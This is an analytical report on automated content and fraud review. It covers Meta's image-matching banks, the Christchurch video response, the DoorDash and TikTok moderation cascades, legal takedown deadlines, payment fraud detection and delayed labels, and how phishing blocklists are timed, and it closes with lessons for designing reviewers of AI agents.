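The Board asked Meta to re-examine banked images when appeals against their removal often succeed, to limit how long this takes, and to publish the banks' error rates for each policy. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, updated in June 2023, Meta accepted the first request in part and promised work on the second. Some teams were to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, if a large enough share of the appeals succeed. Filing thousands of appeals wouldn't be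 enough to trip the breaker, because a reviewer has to agree with some of them.

Meta says that staff for some established banks also identify, within 48 hours, images with high appeal rates. That is much faster than a month, but it covers only the time until somebody notices the image, and the bank can keep deleting copies until somebody makes a decision. Meta moves cleared images into "ignore" banks to avoid repeating the mistake. An ignore bank stores approvals, so its errors will be harder to find.

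Meta refused to publish error rates by policy, arguing that figures for one part of a larger system would mislead. A later step may correct a bank's error, but in the cartoon case the later steps overturned 210 removals without correcting the bank. An error rate for the bank itself would have revealed that.

This refusal also makes later errors hard to trace. Woodrow (2025), in *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*, reported that in August 2025 Meta restored accounts it had wrongly linked to predatory behaviour, including those of a children's gymnastics business. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, described more wrongful deletions and found that a banned user's only appeal often goes to another AI system. Some of these mistakes may have started with a bad bank entry, but outsiders cannot tell which. In *Poem About Political Protest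 in Argentina*, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for assessing one image, which contained slurs, without the rest of the poem that ran across the post. A bank that matches single images always loses this context too, though banking did not cause the error in that case.

A bank also doesn't help with an image that nobody has reviewed. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) covers an AI-generated image of an Indian public figure that a user reported to Meta as pornography. Meta's system automatically closed both the report, after 48 hours without review, and the user's appeal. The post stayed up, so the system was failing open with a latency budget of two days. Meta removed the post and banked the image only after the Oversight Board selected the case.

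### The Christchurch video

The best case for matching banks comes from March 2019, when a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. The broadcast lasted 17 minutes, and fewer than 200 people watched it live. Facebook's automated reviewer didn't flag it, and the first user report arrived 29 minutes after it began. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019), Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, said that about 4,000 people had viewed the original before the company removed it.

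Over the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked at upload. If a person had spent 30 seconds reviewing each blocked copy, the work would have taken 10,000 hours, and more people would have seen the video while copies waited in the queue. Since Facebook's rule against the video didn't depend on who posted it, one stored verdict was right for nearly every copy.

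About 300,000 copies still got through and stayed up until Facebook found them. People had edited the video or filmed it from a screen, and Facebook identified more than 800 visually distinct versions, each of which might need its own entry in the bank. The versions averaged about 1,900 known copies each, so each new entry was well worth adding. Facebook also began to match the soundtrack, which can stay recognisable when the picture changes.

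By these figures, Facebook blocked at upload roughly 80% of the copies it eventually found. The bank's recall is unknown because Facebook has no figure for the copies it missed. Facebook also did not report how many harmless videos the matching removed.

YouTube had the same problem and chose to accept more false alarms. New copies arrived as often as once a second, and the company temporarily let its software remove suspected copies without waiting for human reviewers, the *Washington Post* reported that month. In effect, YouTube chose to fail closed while reviewers could not keep up with the queue. That makes sense for a few days after an attack, when an unusually large share of matches is harmful, but would be harder to defend in an ordinary week.

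### DoorDash's two layers

DoorDash, a food delivery company, checks chat messages between couriers and customers before delivering them. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes an early version of the system with three layers. A free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages, a fast language model cleared most of the rest, and a slower, more precise model scored the remaining 0.2% for profanity, threats and sexual content.

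After several months DoorDash had about 10 million records, which it used to train a small model of its own. That model replaced the first two layers and handles most messages in under 300 milliseconds. Messages it sends to the precise model can take up to three seconds.

DoorDash's figures for how many messages it escalates don't agree. The 2025 article says that the small model handles 99.8% of messages alone. In a 2026 talk also called *SafeChat*, Pereira says that "less than 10%" go to the language model. QCon AI's *After It Works* (2026), a summary of another DoorDash talk, says that roughly 90% never reach it. At 4 million messages a day, the language model could be called anywhere from 8,000 to about 400,000 times daily.

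The escalation rate affects whether messages meet the deadline as well as how much review costs. If 0.2% of messages are escalated, almost all messages could arrive within 300 milliseconds. If 10% are escalated, the slowest 1% of all messages would have to wait for the language model.

The lower figure also fits badly with the amount of abuse DoorDash found. Pereira says a small single-digit percentage of messages were unsafe. If that means 2%, there are 80,000 unsafe messages a day, and a system that escalates only 8,000 messages would be clearing at least nine in ten of the unsafe ones. More likely, the figures come from different versions of the system or different definitions of "unsafe". An operator who copied the 99.8% as a target could end up with a very poor first stage.

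In the configuration Pereira showed, a message goes to the language model only if the small model's unsafe score is above 0.5. That seems high for a first stage, which should favour recall. If the score were an accurate probability, DoorDash would deliver a message with a 40% chance of being abusive without checking it with the language model. The score may not be a true probability, but the small model did miss abuse. It had learned to classify abusive abbreviations as safe, so they never reached the language model. DoorDash learned of the gap when complaints reached its safety staff, then retrained the small model.

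DoorDash plans to keep improving the small model by training it on the language model's judgments. This should reduce false alarms, because the language model reviews every message that the small model flags. But the language model can't find the small model's misses unless DoorDash also sends it some of the messages that the small model cleared. The company did something similar when it tested an image reviewer, having staff spend two weeks checking a sample of the images that the software hadn't flagged as well as those it had.

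If DoorDash's own servers go down, the system sends messages to a slower outside moderation service rather than letting them all through or blocking them all. On voice calls, the listener hears the words before any software can transcribe them, so the system can only end the call and offer to cancel the order.

DoorDash reports about 50% fewer low- and medium-severity safety incidents since the launch. This is a better measure than accuracy on a test set because it counts what happened to people. But the before-and-after comparison has no control group, and the system also gave people new ways to respond to abuse, such as cancelling an order without penalty. DoorDash does not publish a miss rate or a false positive rate for chat.

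### TikTok and Google

TikTok's cascade uses a kind of matching bank as its first stage. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a *router* that compares each new video with a collection of known harmful examples, or "seed videos". The router compares embeddings, so a video with similar content can match even if it isn't a copy. The router filters out 97.5% of videos, and a language model that can interpret images reviews the rest.

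A match here only sends a video for another review, so a wrong entry does much less damage than in the cartoon case. If a harmless dance clip got into the seed bank, TikTok would waste some computation on similar clips, but the second stage could still clear them. The main weakness is that a new kind of harm that resembles none of the seeds never reaches the second stage, though staff can add a seed as soon as they notice the harm.

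In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the cascade took action on 41% more videos on average, with increases ranging from 22% to 66%. Precision rose by 19%. If both are relative increases and cover the same actions, correct actions rose by about 68%. The language model's best F1 was 61.3, compared with 36.8 for the older type of classifier.

Wang and colleagues report that the cascade costs 1.5% as much as running the language model on every video. By the two-stage formula, escalating 2.5% of videos should cost at least 2.5% as much, even if the router cost nothing. The 1.5% must include some further saving, which they don't explain. The saving is large either way, and a platform with hundreds of millions of uploads a day probably couldn't afford to use the language model without it.

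Wang and colleagues tested the language model on 50,000 videos that the router had already selected, so the results can't show how many harmful videos the router dropped. They acknowledge the risk of misses. Suppose that TikTok receives 200 million videos a day, the router drops 195 million of them, and one in 10,000 of those dropped is harmful. The router would miss 19,500 harmful videos a day, but a random check of 50,000 dropped videos would find only five on average. Measuring such a rare error takes a very large sample, which may be why platforms seldom publish the rate.

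An earlier Google system for advertisements went further by applying one review to a whole group of similar images. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that started with 400 million images from 30 days of advertising. Software picked out images that resembled known violations or came from accounts with past violations, removed duplicates, and sampled a varied set from what was left. A language model reviewed about 400,000 images, or one in 1,000, and the system copied its labels to near-duplicates.

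Copying the labels doubled the number of ads marked as violations of the one policy tested, which covers nudity and other sexual content. About half of the positive labels therefore came from stored verdicts on other images. The whole process labelled roughly twice as many images as an older model, with better precision, and helped remove more than 15% of views of violating image ads under that policy.

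Qiao and colleagues don't report how often a copied label was wrong. Two nearly identical ads can differ in the one detail that matters, such as whether a model is wearing a swimsuit. The system also uses both original and copied labels to choose the next images for review, so a wrong label can send more harmless ads like it to review. The system will find more violations of the kinds Google already knows about, and is less likely to find violations from new advertisers if they look unlike anything seen before.

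### Deadlines set by law

Several governments have limited how long a platform may take to remove certain material. The time allowed and the event from which it is counted both vary considerably.

| Rule | Limit | Clock starts with | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) | 24 hours for obviously illegal posts, usually seven days for others | A complaint | January 2018 to May 2024 |
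| EU regulation on terrorist content | One hour | An order from an authority | From June 2022 |
| US Take It Down Act | 48 hours for intimate images shared without consent | A valid request from the person shown or their representative | From May 2026 |
| India's rules for online services | Three hours for official orders (previously 36), two hours for intimate images (previously 24) | An order or a complaint | From February 2026 |

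The EU's Digital Services Act, which has replaced most of the German law, requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely way but sets no general limit in hours. In 2020, France tried to go further than Germany, with a 24-hour limit for hateful posts and a one-hour limit for terrorist content and child abuse images. Its Constitutional Council struck down both limits before they took effect, partly because the 24-hour rule would encourage platforms to remove whatever anyone reported.

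That worry follows from the unequal costs of the two errors. If leaving up an illegal post cost a platform 1,000 times as much as removing a legal one, a platform that cared only about cost would remove any post with more than about a 0.1% chance of being illegal. A short deadline makes this worse, because the platform has less time to check posts and only leaving up an illegal one breaks the law. The German law was milder than this example, because its fines of up to €50 million were for systematic failures, not single mistakes.

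The American law protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, and doesn't require them to give the person who posted it a chance to object. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. In practice they need a matching bank to do this, so a false request could take down every copy of a lawful picture. But this requirement is probably the most valuable part of the law for real victims, who would otherwise have to report each copy separately.

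The EU's one-hour rule is strict, but its direct effect has been small. The European Commission counted at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023, or about 19 a month across the Union. By comparison, Facebook blocked more than a million copies of the Christchurch video in a single day. Any effect the regulation has on most terrorist content must therefore come from what platforms do before they receive an order.

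### Whether the deadlines caused over-removal

Platforms removed only a minority of the items that users reported under the German deadline, which is evidence that they were not deleting content without reviewing it. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27% of reported items, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%, according to the companies' own reports. Echikson and Knodt (2018), in *Germany's NetzDG*, concluded that the law had not caused indiscriminate removal, and the German justice ministry's 2020 evaluation also found no sign of it.

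These null results are weaker than they look. A low removal rate can still include many wrong removals, because users also report posts they merely dislike. If only 5% of reported posts were illegal and a platform removed 20%, at least three quarters of the posts it removed would be legal. Facebook's figures also covered only 1,704 items, and German authorities fined the company in 2019 for leaving complaints out of its report.

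*Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) used a better design, comparing German and Austrian Twitter users before and after the law took effect. Austria had no such law at the time. Hateful language in German tweets about migration fell relative to Austrian ones, but tweets on other topics didn't change measurably. This suggests that the law had some of its intended effect without making people more cautious in general. But the study examined only what remained on Twitter, so it can't show whether each deleted tweet was illegal.

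*Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?*, a 2024 report by the research group The Future of Free Speech, seems at first to show massive over-removal of comments. The group's legal experts judged that 99.7% of deleted comments on the German Facebook pages it studied were lawful, as were 98.9% of those on German YouTube channels. In Sweden, which had no equivalent of the German law, the figure was 94.6% on both platforms.

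The Swedish comparison suggests that the deadline explains only a small part of these numbers. Platforms forbid a lot of legal material, including spam, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. The remaining difference of about five percentage points could come from the law or from different pages, topics or legal standards in the two countries.

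The most direct evidence of over-removal comes from India. In 2011 Rishabh Dara, a researcher working with the Centre for Internet and Society, sent deliberately flawed removal requests to seven online services. The rules at the time gave them 36 hours to act. Dara reports in *Intermediary Liability in India* that six of the seven removed more than the request justified. The sample was tiny and had no comparison group with a longer deadline, so the fear of liability may have mattered more than the time limit. Still, services seem unlikely to check such requests more carefully in three hours than in 36.

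India's change in 2026 would make a much better natural experiment, because the deadline for official orders fell to one-twelfth of its previous length on a known date. Researchers would need a sample of posts removed before and after the change, with an independent judgment of each. Appeals could provide some of this data, but only for removals that people dispute. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body, overturned 52% of the removals it was able to review between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). People are more likely to dispute a removal they think is wrong, so the error rate among all removals is presumably much lower.

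### When faster removal helps

The benefit of a short deadline depends on how quickly a post spreads. In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) used a model in which each harmful post sets off others, which set off more in turn. They found that removal within 24 hours can still substantially reduce the harm from the most harmful content, even on a platform as fast-moving as Twitter.

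This is surprising, because half of the reactions to a typical tweet come within about 24 minutes. The simplest version of such a model shows why it can be true. Let n be the average number of further posts that each post directly sets off (less than one), h the time by which half of them appear, and D the delay before removal. If removal stops all further spread, the share of the spread that it prevents is

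share prevented = 2^(−(1 − n) × D/h)

The table uses a half-life of 24 minutes and three invented values of n.

| Posts set off directly by each post | Further posts without removal | Prevented after 1 hour | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 42% | 7% | almost none | almost none |
| 0.9 | 9 | 84% | 59% | 2% | almost none |
| 0.98 | 49 | 97% | 90% | 44% | 19% |

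For an ordinary post that sets off only one other in total, a 24-hour removal deadline has almost no effect, and even three hours is too slow. For a post that would set off 49 others, removal after a day still prevents about 21 of them. Reviewers' time is therefore best spent on posts likely to keep spreading, and a rule that gives every complaint the same deadline can pull staff away from them. On YouTube, where Schneider and Rizoiu put the half-life at nearly nine days, removal after 24 hours would prevent about 96% of the spread even for a post that sets off only one other (n = 0.5).

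The formula counts delay from the moment of posting, but the legal deadlines run from a complaint or an order, which may come hours or weeks later. Shortening India's limit from 36 hours to three can therefore reduce the delay by at most 33 hours, however long the post was up before anyone complained. Intimate images are also an exception to any calculation based on spread alone, because a single view by a colleague or relative can do serious harm.

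The formula also assumes that removal stops all further spread, which is false once people have saved copies. Before anyone reported the Christchurch broadcast to Facebook, a user of the message board 8chan had already posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Without a matching bank to detect the copies, even a one-hour limit that started with the broadcast would have been too late to contain the video.

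## Records from payment fraud detection

Banks have reviewed payments automatically for decades, and their regulators make them report the fraud that gets through. As a result, payments have official figures on missed harm, which chat filters and AI agents mostly lack. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank publish these figures jointly. The EBA's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) puts fraud across the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

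### One card payment, from checkout to answer

Suppose someone buys an €80 pair of shoes online. The shop sends the card details to its bank or processor, the *acquirer*. The acquirer then sends an authorisation request to Visa, as PYMNTS's *How AI Helps Visa 'Step In' (Smartly) When Issuers Go Offline* describes. Visa passes the request to the *issuer*, the bank that provided the card. The issuer checks the balance and applies its own rules, such as a daily spending limit. A model also scores the payment for fraud, and the issuer declines it if the score is above a threshold.

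The fraud model gets only a small part of the time available. Stripe's two-second limit, for example, covers a business's entire response. Feedzai, which scores payments for banks, has to finish within 0.2 seconds for some customers. That limit applies at the 99.999th percentile, so only one payment in 100,000 may take longer.

If the issuer doesn't answer in time, the card network can decide in its place, using rules the issuer set in advance. This is called *stand-in processing*, and the Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* says it takes milliseconds. Paymentology's *Stand-in Processing* describes a similar service from a payment processor, which approves payments that meet the issuer's criteria and declines the rest when the issuer is late to respond. Stand-in processing is therefore a compromise between failing open and failing closed, because a simpler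 reviewer decides when the main one doesn't answer.

Simple rules can be very strict. Visa's *Smarter STIP* reports that the company's stand-in rules approved 67% of payments, while issuers approve 93% when they are available. Visa counts about 101 million payments a year during outages. If those resemble ordinary payments, the rules would decline roughly 26 million that issuers would have approved. In February 2019, a large Canadian processor was unavailable for eight hours, and all 600,000 of its payments were declined.

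In 2020 Visa introduced a model that predicts what each issuer would have decided. Visa says the model matches issuers' decisions more than 95% of the time, although its marketing page gives the figure as "up to 95%". Either figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if issuers approve 93% of payments, a system that approved every payment would match their decisions 93% of the time.

A model that matches the issuer's decisions 95% of the time can also make many wrong approvals. Suppose the model and the issuer each approve 93% of payments but disagree on 5%. The model then approves 2.5% of all payments that the issuer would have declined, which is more than a third of the issuer's declines. Most of these wouldn't be fraud, since issuers decline far more payments for other reasons, such as a low balance. Visa stresses that this isn't a fraud model, so the match rate is very little guide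 to how much fraud it would stop.

The right fallback can also depend on why the issuer isn't responding. Mastercard lets issuers prepare different stand-in settings for planned maintenance and for cyberattacks. This seems sensible, because fraud is probably no more common during planned maintenance than at other times, but an attacker might cause an outage to get payments through.

### A better model within the same deadline

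In *Interleaved Sequence RNNs for Fraud Detection* (2020), Branco, Abreu and colleagues at Feedzai measured the accuracy and delay of the same kind of system. They used private data from two European financial institutions, so outsiders can't check the results.

A €10,000 payment may be normal for one customer and suspicious for another, so a fraud model needs the card's history. The usual method is to calculate about 100 summaries of that history, such as the number of payments in the last 24 hours, and give them to a decision-tree model. Branco and colleagues instead used a recurrent neural network, which keeps a short list of numbers, or *state*, for each card. When a payment arrives, the system fetches the state, combines it with the new payment, and produces a fraud score and an updated state. This takes the same time however long the card's history is.

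On the first dataset, the network's recall was 9.7 percentage points higher than the older model's, with both set so that 15% of alerts were real fraud. Recall by value rose by only 1.5 points, so the extra frauds it caught must have been mostly small. On the second dataset, where about one payment in 7,000 was fraudulent, recall rose by 3.2 points with alerts fixed at 5,000 a day.

The more accurate model was slower on average, at 4.1 milliseconds compared with two to three for Feedzai's usual set-up. An operator who simply chose the fastest model would have given up that recall to save a millisecond or two that nobody needed. What matters for the deadline is the tail:

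| Share of payments scored | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 99% | 10 milliseconds |
| 99.9% | 43 milliseconds |
| 99.99% | 76 milliseconds |
| 99.999% | 127 milliseconds |

These times come from a full day at 500 payments a second, or about 43 million payments. A shorter test might not have included enough slow cases to measure the last row.

The system probably met the latency limit only because it saves each card's new state to disk in the background. Saving took 0.05 milliseconds on average, but about 400 milliseconds at the 99.999th percentile, twice the whole budget. The system also keeps a copy in memory in case the same card is used again within seconds. This cache stores the card's history, not a verdict, so every payment still gets a new decision.

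### Why a fast reviewer's misses stay hidden

A bank usually learns quickly whether an alert was right, because an investigator checks it. Nobody checks the payments that the model allowed, so the bank finds out about missed fraud only if the customer notices and complains, which may take weeks.

Suppose a bank handles a million card payments in one day, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its model raises 500 alerts, and investigators confirm that 75 are fraud. Customers report another 100 frauds over the next two months, and the remaining 25 are never discovered.

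| When the bank measures recall | Frauds it knows about | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|
| The same day, from investigated alerts | 75 | 100% |
| Two months later | 175 | 43% |
| If every fraud came to light | 200 | 37.5% |

A reviewer can therefore appear to make no mistakes on the day and still miss most fraud. If the bank switched to a faster model that missed more fraud, the alerts would not reveal the extra misses, and complaints would arrive only after the new model had been running for weeks.

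The model also learns from a biased sample. The newest labels come only from payments it already flagged as suspicious, and the labels for all other payments are months old. If the bank labels every payment without a complaint as harmless, it will train the model to treat some frauds as safe. A blocked payment never goes through, so no complaint can confirm that it was fraud.

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend training one model on recent alerts that investigators have checked and another on older payments whose outcomes are now known, then combining the scores. If a bank pools all the data, the older payments outweigh the recent alerts because there are so many more of them. Separate models help the bank notice new tactics, but they can't supply labels for recent fraud that raised no alert. To get those labels, the bank would have to audit payments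 without alerts, and only one in 8,000 such payments is fraudulent in the example.

Complaints aren't a random sample of frauds either. According to the *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) of the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement, France's payment-security body, victims reported about 39% of online card fraud to a police website in 2025. The average fraudulent payment they reported was €178, compared with €60 for all fraudulent payments in the Observatoire's own figures. Banks hear about many more cases than the police do, but a model trained only on complaints would probably still get too few examples of small frauds.

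Delayed labels can change whether fraud seems to be rising or falling. In October 2024, Britain began requiring banks to refund most victims of *authorised push payment* scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. An official evaluation found that losses then fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, 2026). But the banking industry's figures show that losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million (Seers, *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect*, Reuters, 2026).

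Both counts can be right. UK Finance (2026), the industry body, counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while the evaluation counted it on the date of the payment. Dating by payment makes recent months look too good, because some victims haven't yet realised what happened. Romance scam victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise. Dating by claim can attribute last year's misses to this year's reviewer. The two counts also compare different periods, and UK Finance includes business and international payments that the refund rules don't cover.

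### Are instant transfers riskier because review is shorter?

An instant bank transfer in Europe takes less than ten seconds, whereas an ordinary one can take until the next business day. The bank often can't recover the money from an instant transfer. The EBA (2024) found that the fraud rate for instant transfers was about ten times as high as for ordinary ones, using data from 18 countries for the first half of 2022. In France, the ratio was about 20 to 1 in 2025.

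| Type of payment in France, 2025 | Fraud as a share of value |
|---|---|
| Ordinary euro transfers | 0.0020% |
| Instant transfers | 0.0408% |
| All transfers through online banking | 0.0063% |
| Transfers through companies' file-based channels | 0.0002% |
| Card payments in person | 0.011% |
| Card payments online | 0.124% |

The EBA says it is too early to identify why the fraud rate is ten or twenty times as high for instant transfers as for ordinary ones, and it mentions at least two possible causes besides the shorter review. Criminals may prefer a payment that the bank can't reverse, even if the review is just as good. Companies also use instant transfers less than private customers do, and their large, routine payments lower the fraud rate for ordinary transfers.

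Payment size accounts for much of the gap. In early 2022, there were almost 10% as many instant transfers as ordinary ones, but their total value was only a little over 2% as much, so the average ordinary transfer was more than four times as large. The average fraudulent ordinary transfer was only about 1.3 times as large as the average fraudulent instant one (€2,967 compared with €2,299). A tenfold gap by value is therefore only about a threefold gap by number of payments. This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures cover different countries, but it leaves a much smaller gap for short review to explain.

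Fraud rates also depend on the customer and the channel. French companies' file-based transfers had about one thirtieth the fraud rate of transfers through online banking. But instant transfers had more than six times the rate for online banking as a whole, so the channel probably isn't the only factor.

Card payments also provide evidence that short deadlines alone don't explain fraud rates. Online and in-shop card payments both need an answer within seconds, but the fraud rate in France is about 11 times as high online. Thieves can use stolen card details online without having the card, which affects the fraud rate much more than another second of review would.

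Fraud rates for instant transfers also changed while the ten-second limit stayed the same. Between early 2022 and late 2024, the value of instant transfers in the EBA's sample grew by 74% and the value of fraud by 59%, so the fraud rate by value fell by about 9%. Over the same period, the number of transfers rose by 98% and the number of frauds by 175%, so the fraud rate by number rose by about 39% and the average amount stolen per fraud fell.

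Time may still matter despite these findings. The EBA notes that speed makes it technically harder to monitor instant transfers and deal with suspicious ones. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar customers sending similar payments under the same refund rules, changing only the review time.

### Rules that give banks more time

Britain came close to such an experiment on 30 October 2024, when it let banks delay suspicious payments. According to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum*, a payment normally has to arrive by the end of the next business day, and the new power adds up to 72 hours. The deadline for a payment ordered on a Monday would move from Tuesday to Friday.

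A draft of the UK Government's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) requires a bank to have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer before it delays a payment. The bank can delay the payment only for as long as it needs to contact the payer or others who may help. Regulators describe four business days as the maximum delay, not the standard one.

The hold effectively turns review into a cascade, with a phone call as the slow second stage. The first stage still has to flag a scam before the money leaves, and British banks send most transfers within seconds. The phone call can also fail, since a victim who still trusts the scammer may tell the bank to send the money.

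National fraud totals can't show how much the hold helped, because the refund rules, which had started only three weeks earlier, also gave banks a strong reason to stop more scams. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that stronger controls seem to have made some payments more difficult, with limited evidence of wider harm to customers or businesses. To judge the hold, we would need to know how many held payments were scams, how many of those the bank stopped, and how many legitimate payments were delayed.

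In October 2021, Brazil set a default limit of 1,000 reais on personal transfers made between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. through Pix, the instant payment system run by its central bank. It did so partly because robbers were forcing people to send money at night. Customers can ask for a higher limit, but the increase takes at least a day. The limit reduces how much money is lost when review misses a fraudulent transfer, without improving the review itself.

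From November 2021, a bank that received a suspicious Pix payment could hold the money for up to 72 hours. The payment still left the sender's account at once, but the recipient couldn't spend it yet. This design is clever because it lets a payment be fast without making it immediately irrevocable. Its effect is hard to isolate in national totals because the two rules began within weeks of each other and Pix use was growing quickly.

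The results are clearer for French cheques. The Observatoire recommended in 2021 that banks block or delay suspicious deposits. In 2025 such measures stopped 41% of fraudulent deposits by value, or €158 million, while €229 million got through. The figure combines blocking with delay, so we can't tell how much the extra time contributed. It also doesn't account for the harm to people whose legitimate cheques were delayed.

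### Trusted payees as stored approvals

European banks normally have to confirm a payer's identity with two independent checks, such as a password and a code on a phone. This is called *strong customer authentication*. A customer can complete it once to add a landlord or relative to a list of trusted payees, and the bank may then skip it for later payments to that payee.

The exemption works like a verdict cache keyed by payee, regardless of the amount or reason for the payment. The EBA describes no expiry time. But the stored approval covers only authentication, so the bank's fraud model can still score each payment.

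The EBA publishes fraud rates for these payments, which makes this one of the few stored approvals with a public record of harm.

| Payments to trusted payees | Fraud by value | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfers, 2022–2024 | 0.003–0.004% | about 0.001% for all transfers |
| Online and other remote card payments, late 2022 | 0.19% | – |
| The same, late 2024 | 0.02% | 0.091% for all remote card payments in 2024 |
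| Remote payments from prepaid electronic balances, 2024 | 0.023% | 0.020% for all such payments |

Bank transfers to trusted payees have three or four times the average fraud rate. This doesn't prove that skipping authentication causes fraud, because the average includes very large company payments with almost no fraud. Transfers with strong authentication also have a higher fraud rate than exempt transfers as a whole, probably because banks use it for riskier payments. For card payments to trusted payees, the fraud rate fell by about nine tenths in two years, so the rate seems to depend heavily on which payments banks exempt.

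Strong authentication can't stop a scam in which the real customer makes the payment. Scams that tricked the payer accounted for 74% of the value of transfer fraud in 2024. If a romance scammer persuades a victim to add them as a trusted payee, the victim passes the authentication check, and that approval could cover all later payments. Repeating the check for each payment would help only if the interruption made the victim reconsider.

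Limits may make a standing approval safer. In Britain, a *variable recurring payment* lets a customer approve a series of payments in advance, up to agreed amounts. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor* (2026) reports less fraud in variable recurring payments than in single immediate payments. But customers often use them to move money between their own accounts, which is safer anyway.

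European rules also make the bank liable for unauthorised payments when it chooses to skip authentication, so a bank that relies too readily on a stored approval loses its own money.

### What carries over to AI reviewers

The stand-in reviewer is probably the easiest idea to borrow. When an AI agent's main reviewer times out, the system could use a small model or a short list of safe actions instead of allowing or blocking everything. Holds also suit agent actions that can wait. The system could hold a request to delete a server until a person has checked it, while letting routine commands go ahead.

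The way banks set their thresholds is much harder to borrow, because banks can measure their errors in money. Suppose that wrongly holding a transfer costs a bank €5 in staff time and annoyance. The average fraudulent transfer in Europe in 2024 was €2,155, so if the bank had to cover the whole loss, it should hold any transfer of that size with more than about a 0.23% chance of fraud. No agreed price exists for a leaked password or for instructions that help someone build a weapon, so an AI company has to choose its own.

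The party that runs the reviewer also has to bear the losses from its mistakes. European customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud in 2024. A bank that covered only the other 15% would save money by waiting until the chance of fraud reached about 1.5% before acting, which is more than six times the earlier threshold. Refund rules can correct this, and the British evaluation found that they strengthened banks' incentives to invest in prevention. An AI company that doesn't pay for the harm its reviewer misses has the same reason to be too lenient, and refunds would not be enough to make up for some of that harm.

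The biggest difference between payment fraud detection and AI safety review is in the labels. A fraud victim eventually sees that money is missing and has a reason to tell the bank. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot has reason to keep quiet, and an agent's bad change to a program may go unnoticed for years. European regulators can let banks skip authentication on low-risk online payments of up to €500 if their fraud rates stay low. Regulators couldn't apply the same condition to an AI reviewer unless someone first looked for the cases it missed.

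## Measurements of attackers who exploit the delay between check and use

In computer security, the gap between check and use is known as "time of check to time of use". In the classic case, a program checks that a user may change a file, then opens the file by name a moment later. If somebody swaps in a different file between the two steps, the program opens a file it never checked, no matter how accurate the check was.

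Attackers can exploit timing in other ways. A phishing site, which imitates a bank or a shop, can steal passwords before any reviewer has seen it. An attacker can also overload a reviewer so that it misses its deadline. The best measurements are of phishing sites, because researchers can see when they appear, when browsers start to warn about them, and when they vanish.

### How a browser checks a website

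Google Safe Browsing is a list of harmful sites that Chrome, Safari and Firefox use to warn people. Until 2024, Chrome's standard setting relied on a copy of the list on the user's device, which it updated every 30 to 60 minutes, according to Google (2024). The copy holds shortened hashes of web addresses. If an address matches one, the browser asks Google's server to confirm the match. Otherwise, the page opens at once. In effect, the stored list is a verdict cache that approves everything not on it, so a new phishing site counts as approved until Google has listed it and the browser has fetched the update.

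Google switched to checking sites against its server in real time because most unsafe sites now exist for less than ten minutes. The list of unsafe sites had also grown too large for some devices. In *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, Li and Bawa (2024) expected the change to block 25% more phishing attempts.

That gain is surprisingly small if sites really last only ten minutes. Suppose a site stays online for L minutes after Google lists it, people visit at a steady rate, and each browser updates its stored list every T minutes. The list then protects a share L/(2T) of visits if L is shorter than T, and 1 − T/(2L) if L is longer.

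| Time online after listing | Visits protected, updates every 30 minutes | Visits protected, updates every 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 17% | 8% |
| 2 hours | 88% | 75% |
| 5.5 hours | 95% | 91% |

A real-time check would protect all these visits. For ten-minute sites, it would block 6 to 12 times as many attempts as the stored list. A gain of only 25% means the stored list was blocking 80% of what the real-time check would, which is consistent with sites staying up for 75 to 150 minutes after listing. Both of Google's figures can be right if the typical site goes offline within minutes but most victims visit sites that last longer.

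The real-time check adds a network request to the page load, so Chrome first looks in two caches in memory. One holds sites known to be safe, and the other holds earlier results that Google lets Chrome reuse until they expire. If neither cache shows whether the site is safe, Chrome sends an encrypted, shortened hash through a separate company's server, which hides the user's network address from Google.

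Chrome later began letting pages load while this check runs. Google's *Optimizing Safe Browsing checks in Chrome* reports that the company studied the timing and found it "extremely unlikely" that someone would have typed in a password before the warning appeared. Before loading a page, Chrome still checks it against a local list of sites known to attack the browser itself. This seems sensible, because a fake login page needs time to do harm and an attack on the browser may not.

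### How many victims arrive before the verdict

*PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei et al., 2020) measured how quickly blocklists respond to a report. In 2019, with PayPal's permission, the researchers launched 2,862 harmless copies of its login page in six rounds over nine months. They reported most of the copies to Google and several anti-phishing organisations, then checked the pages in six desktop browsers at least every ten minutes for a week.

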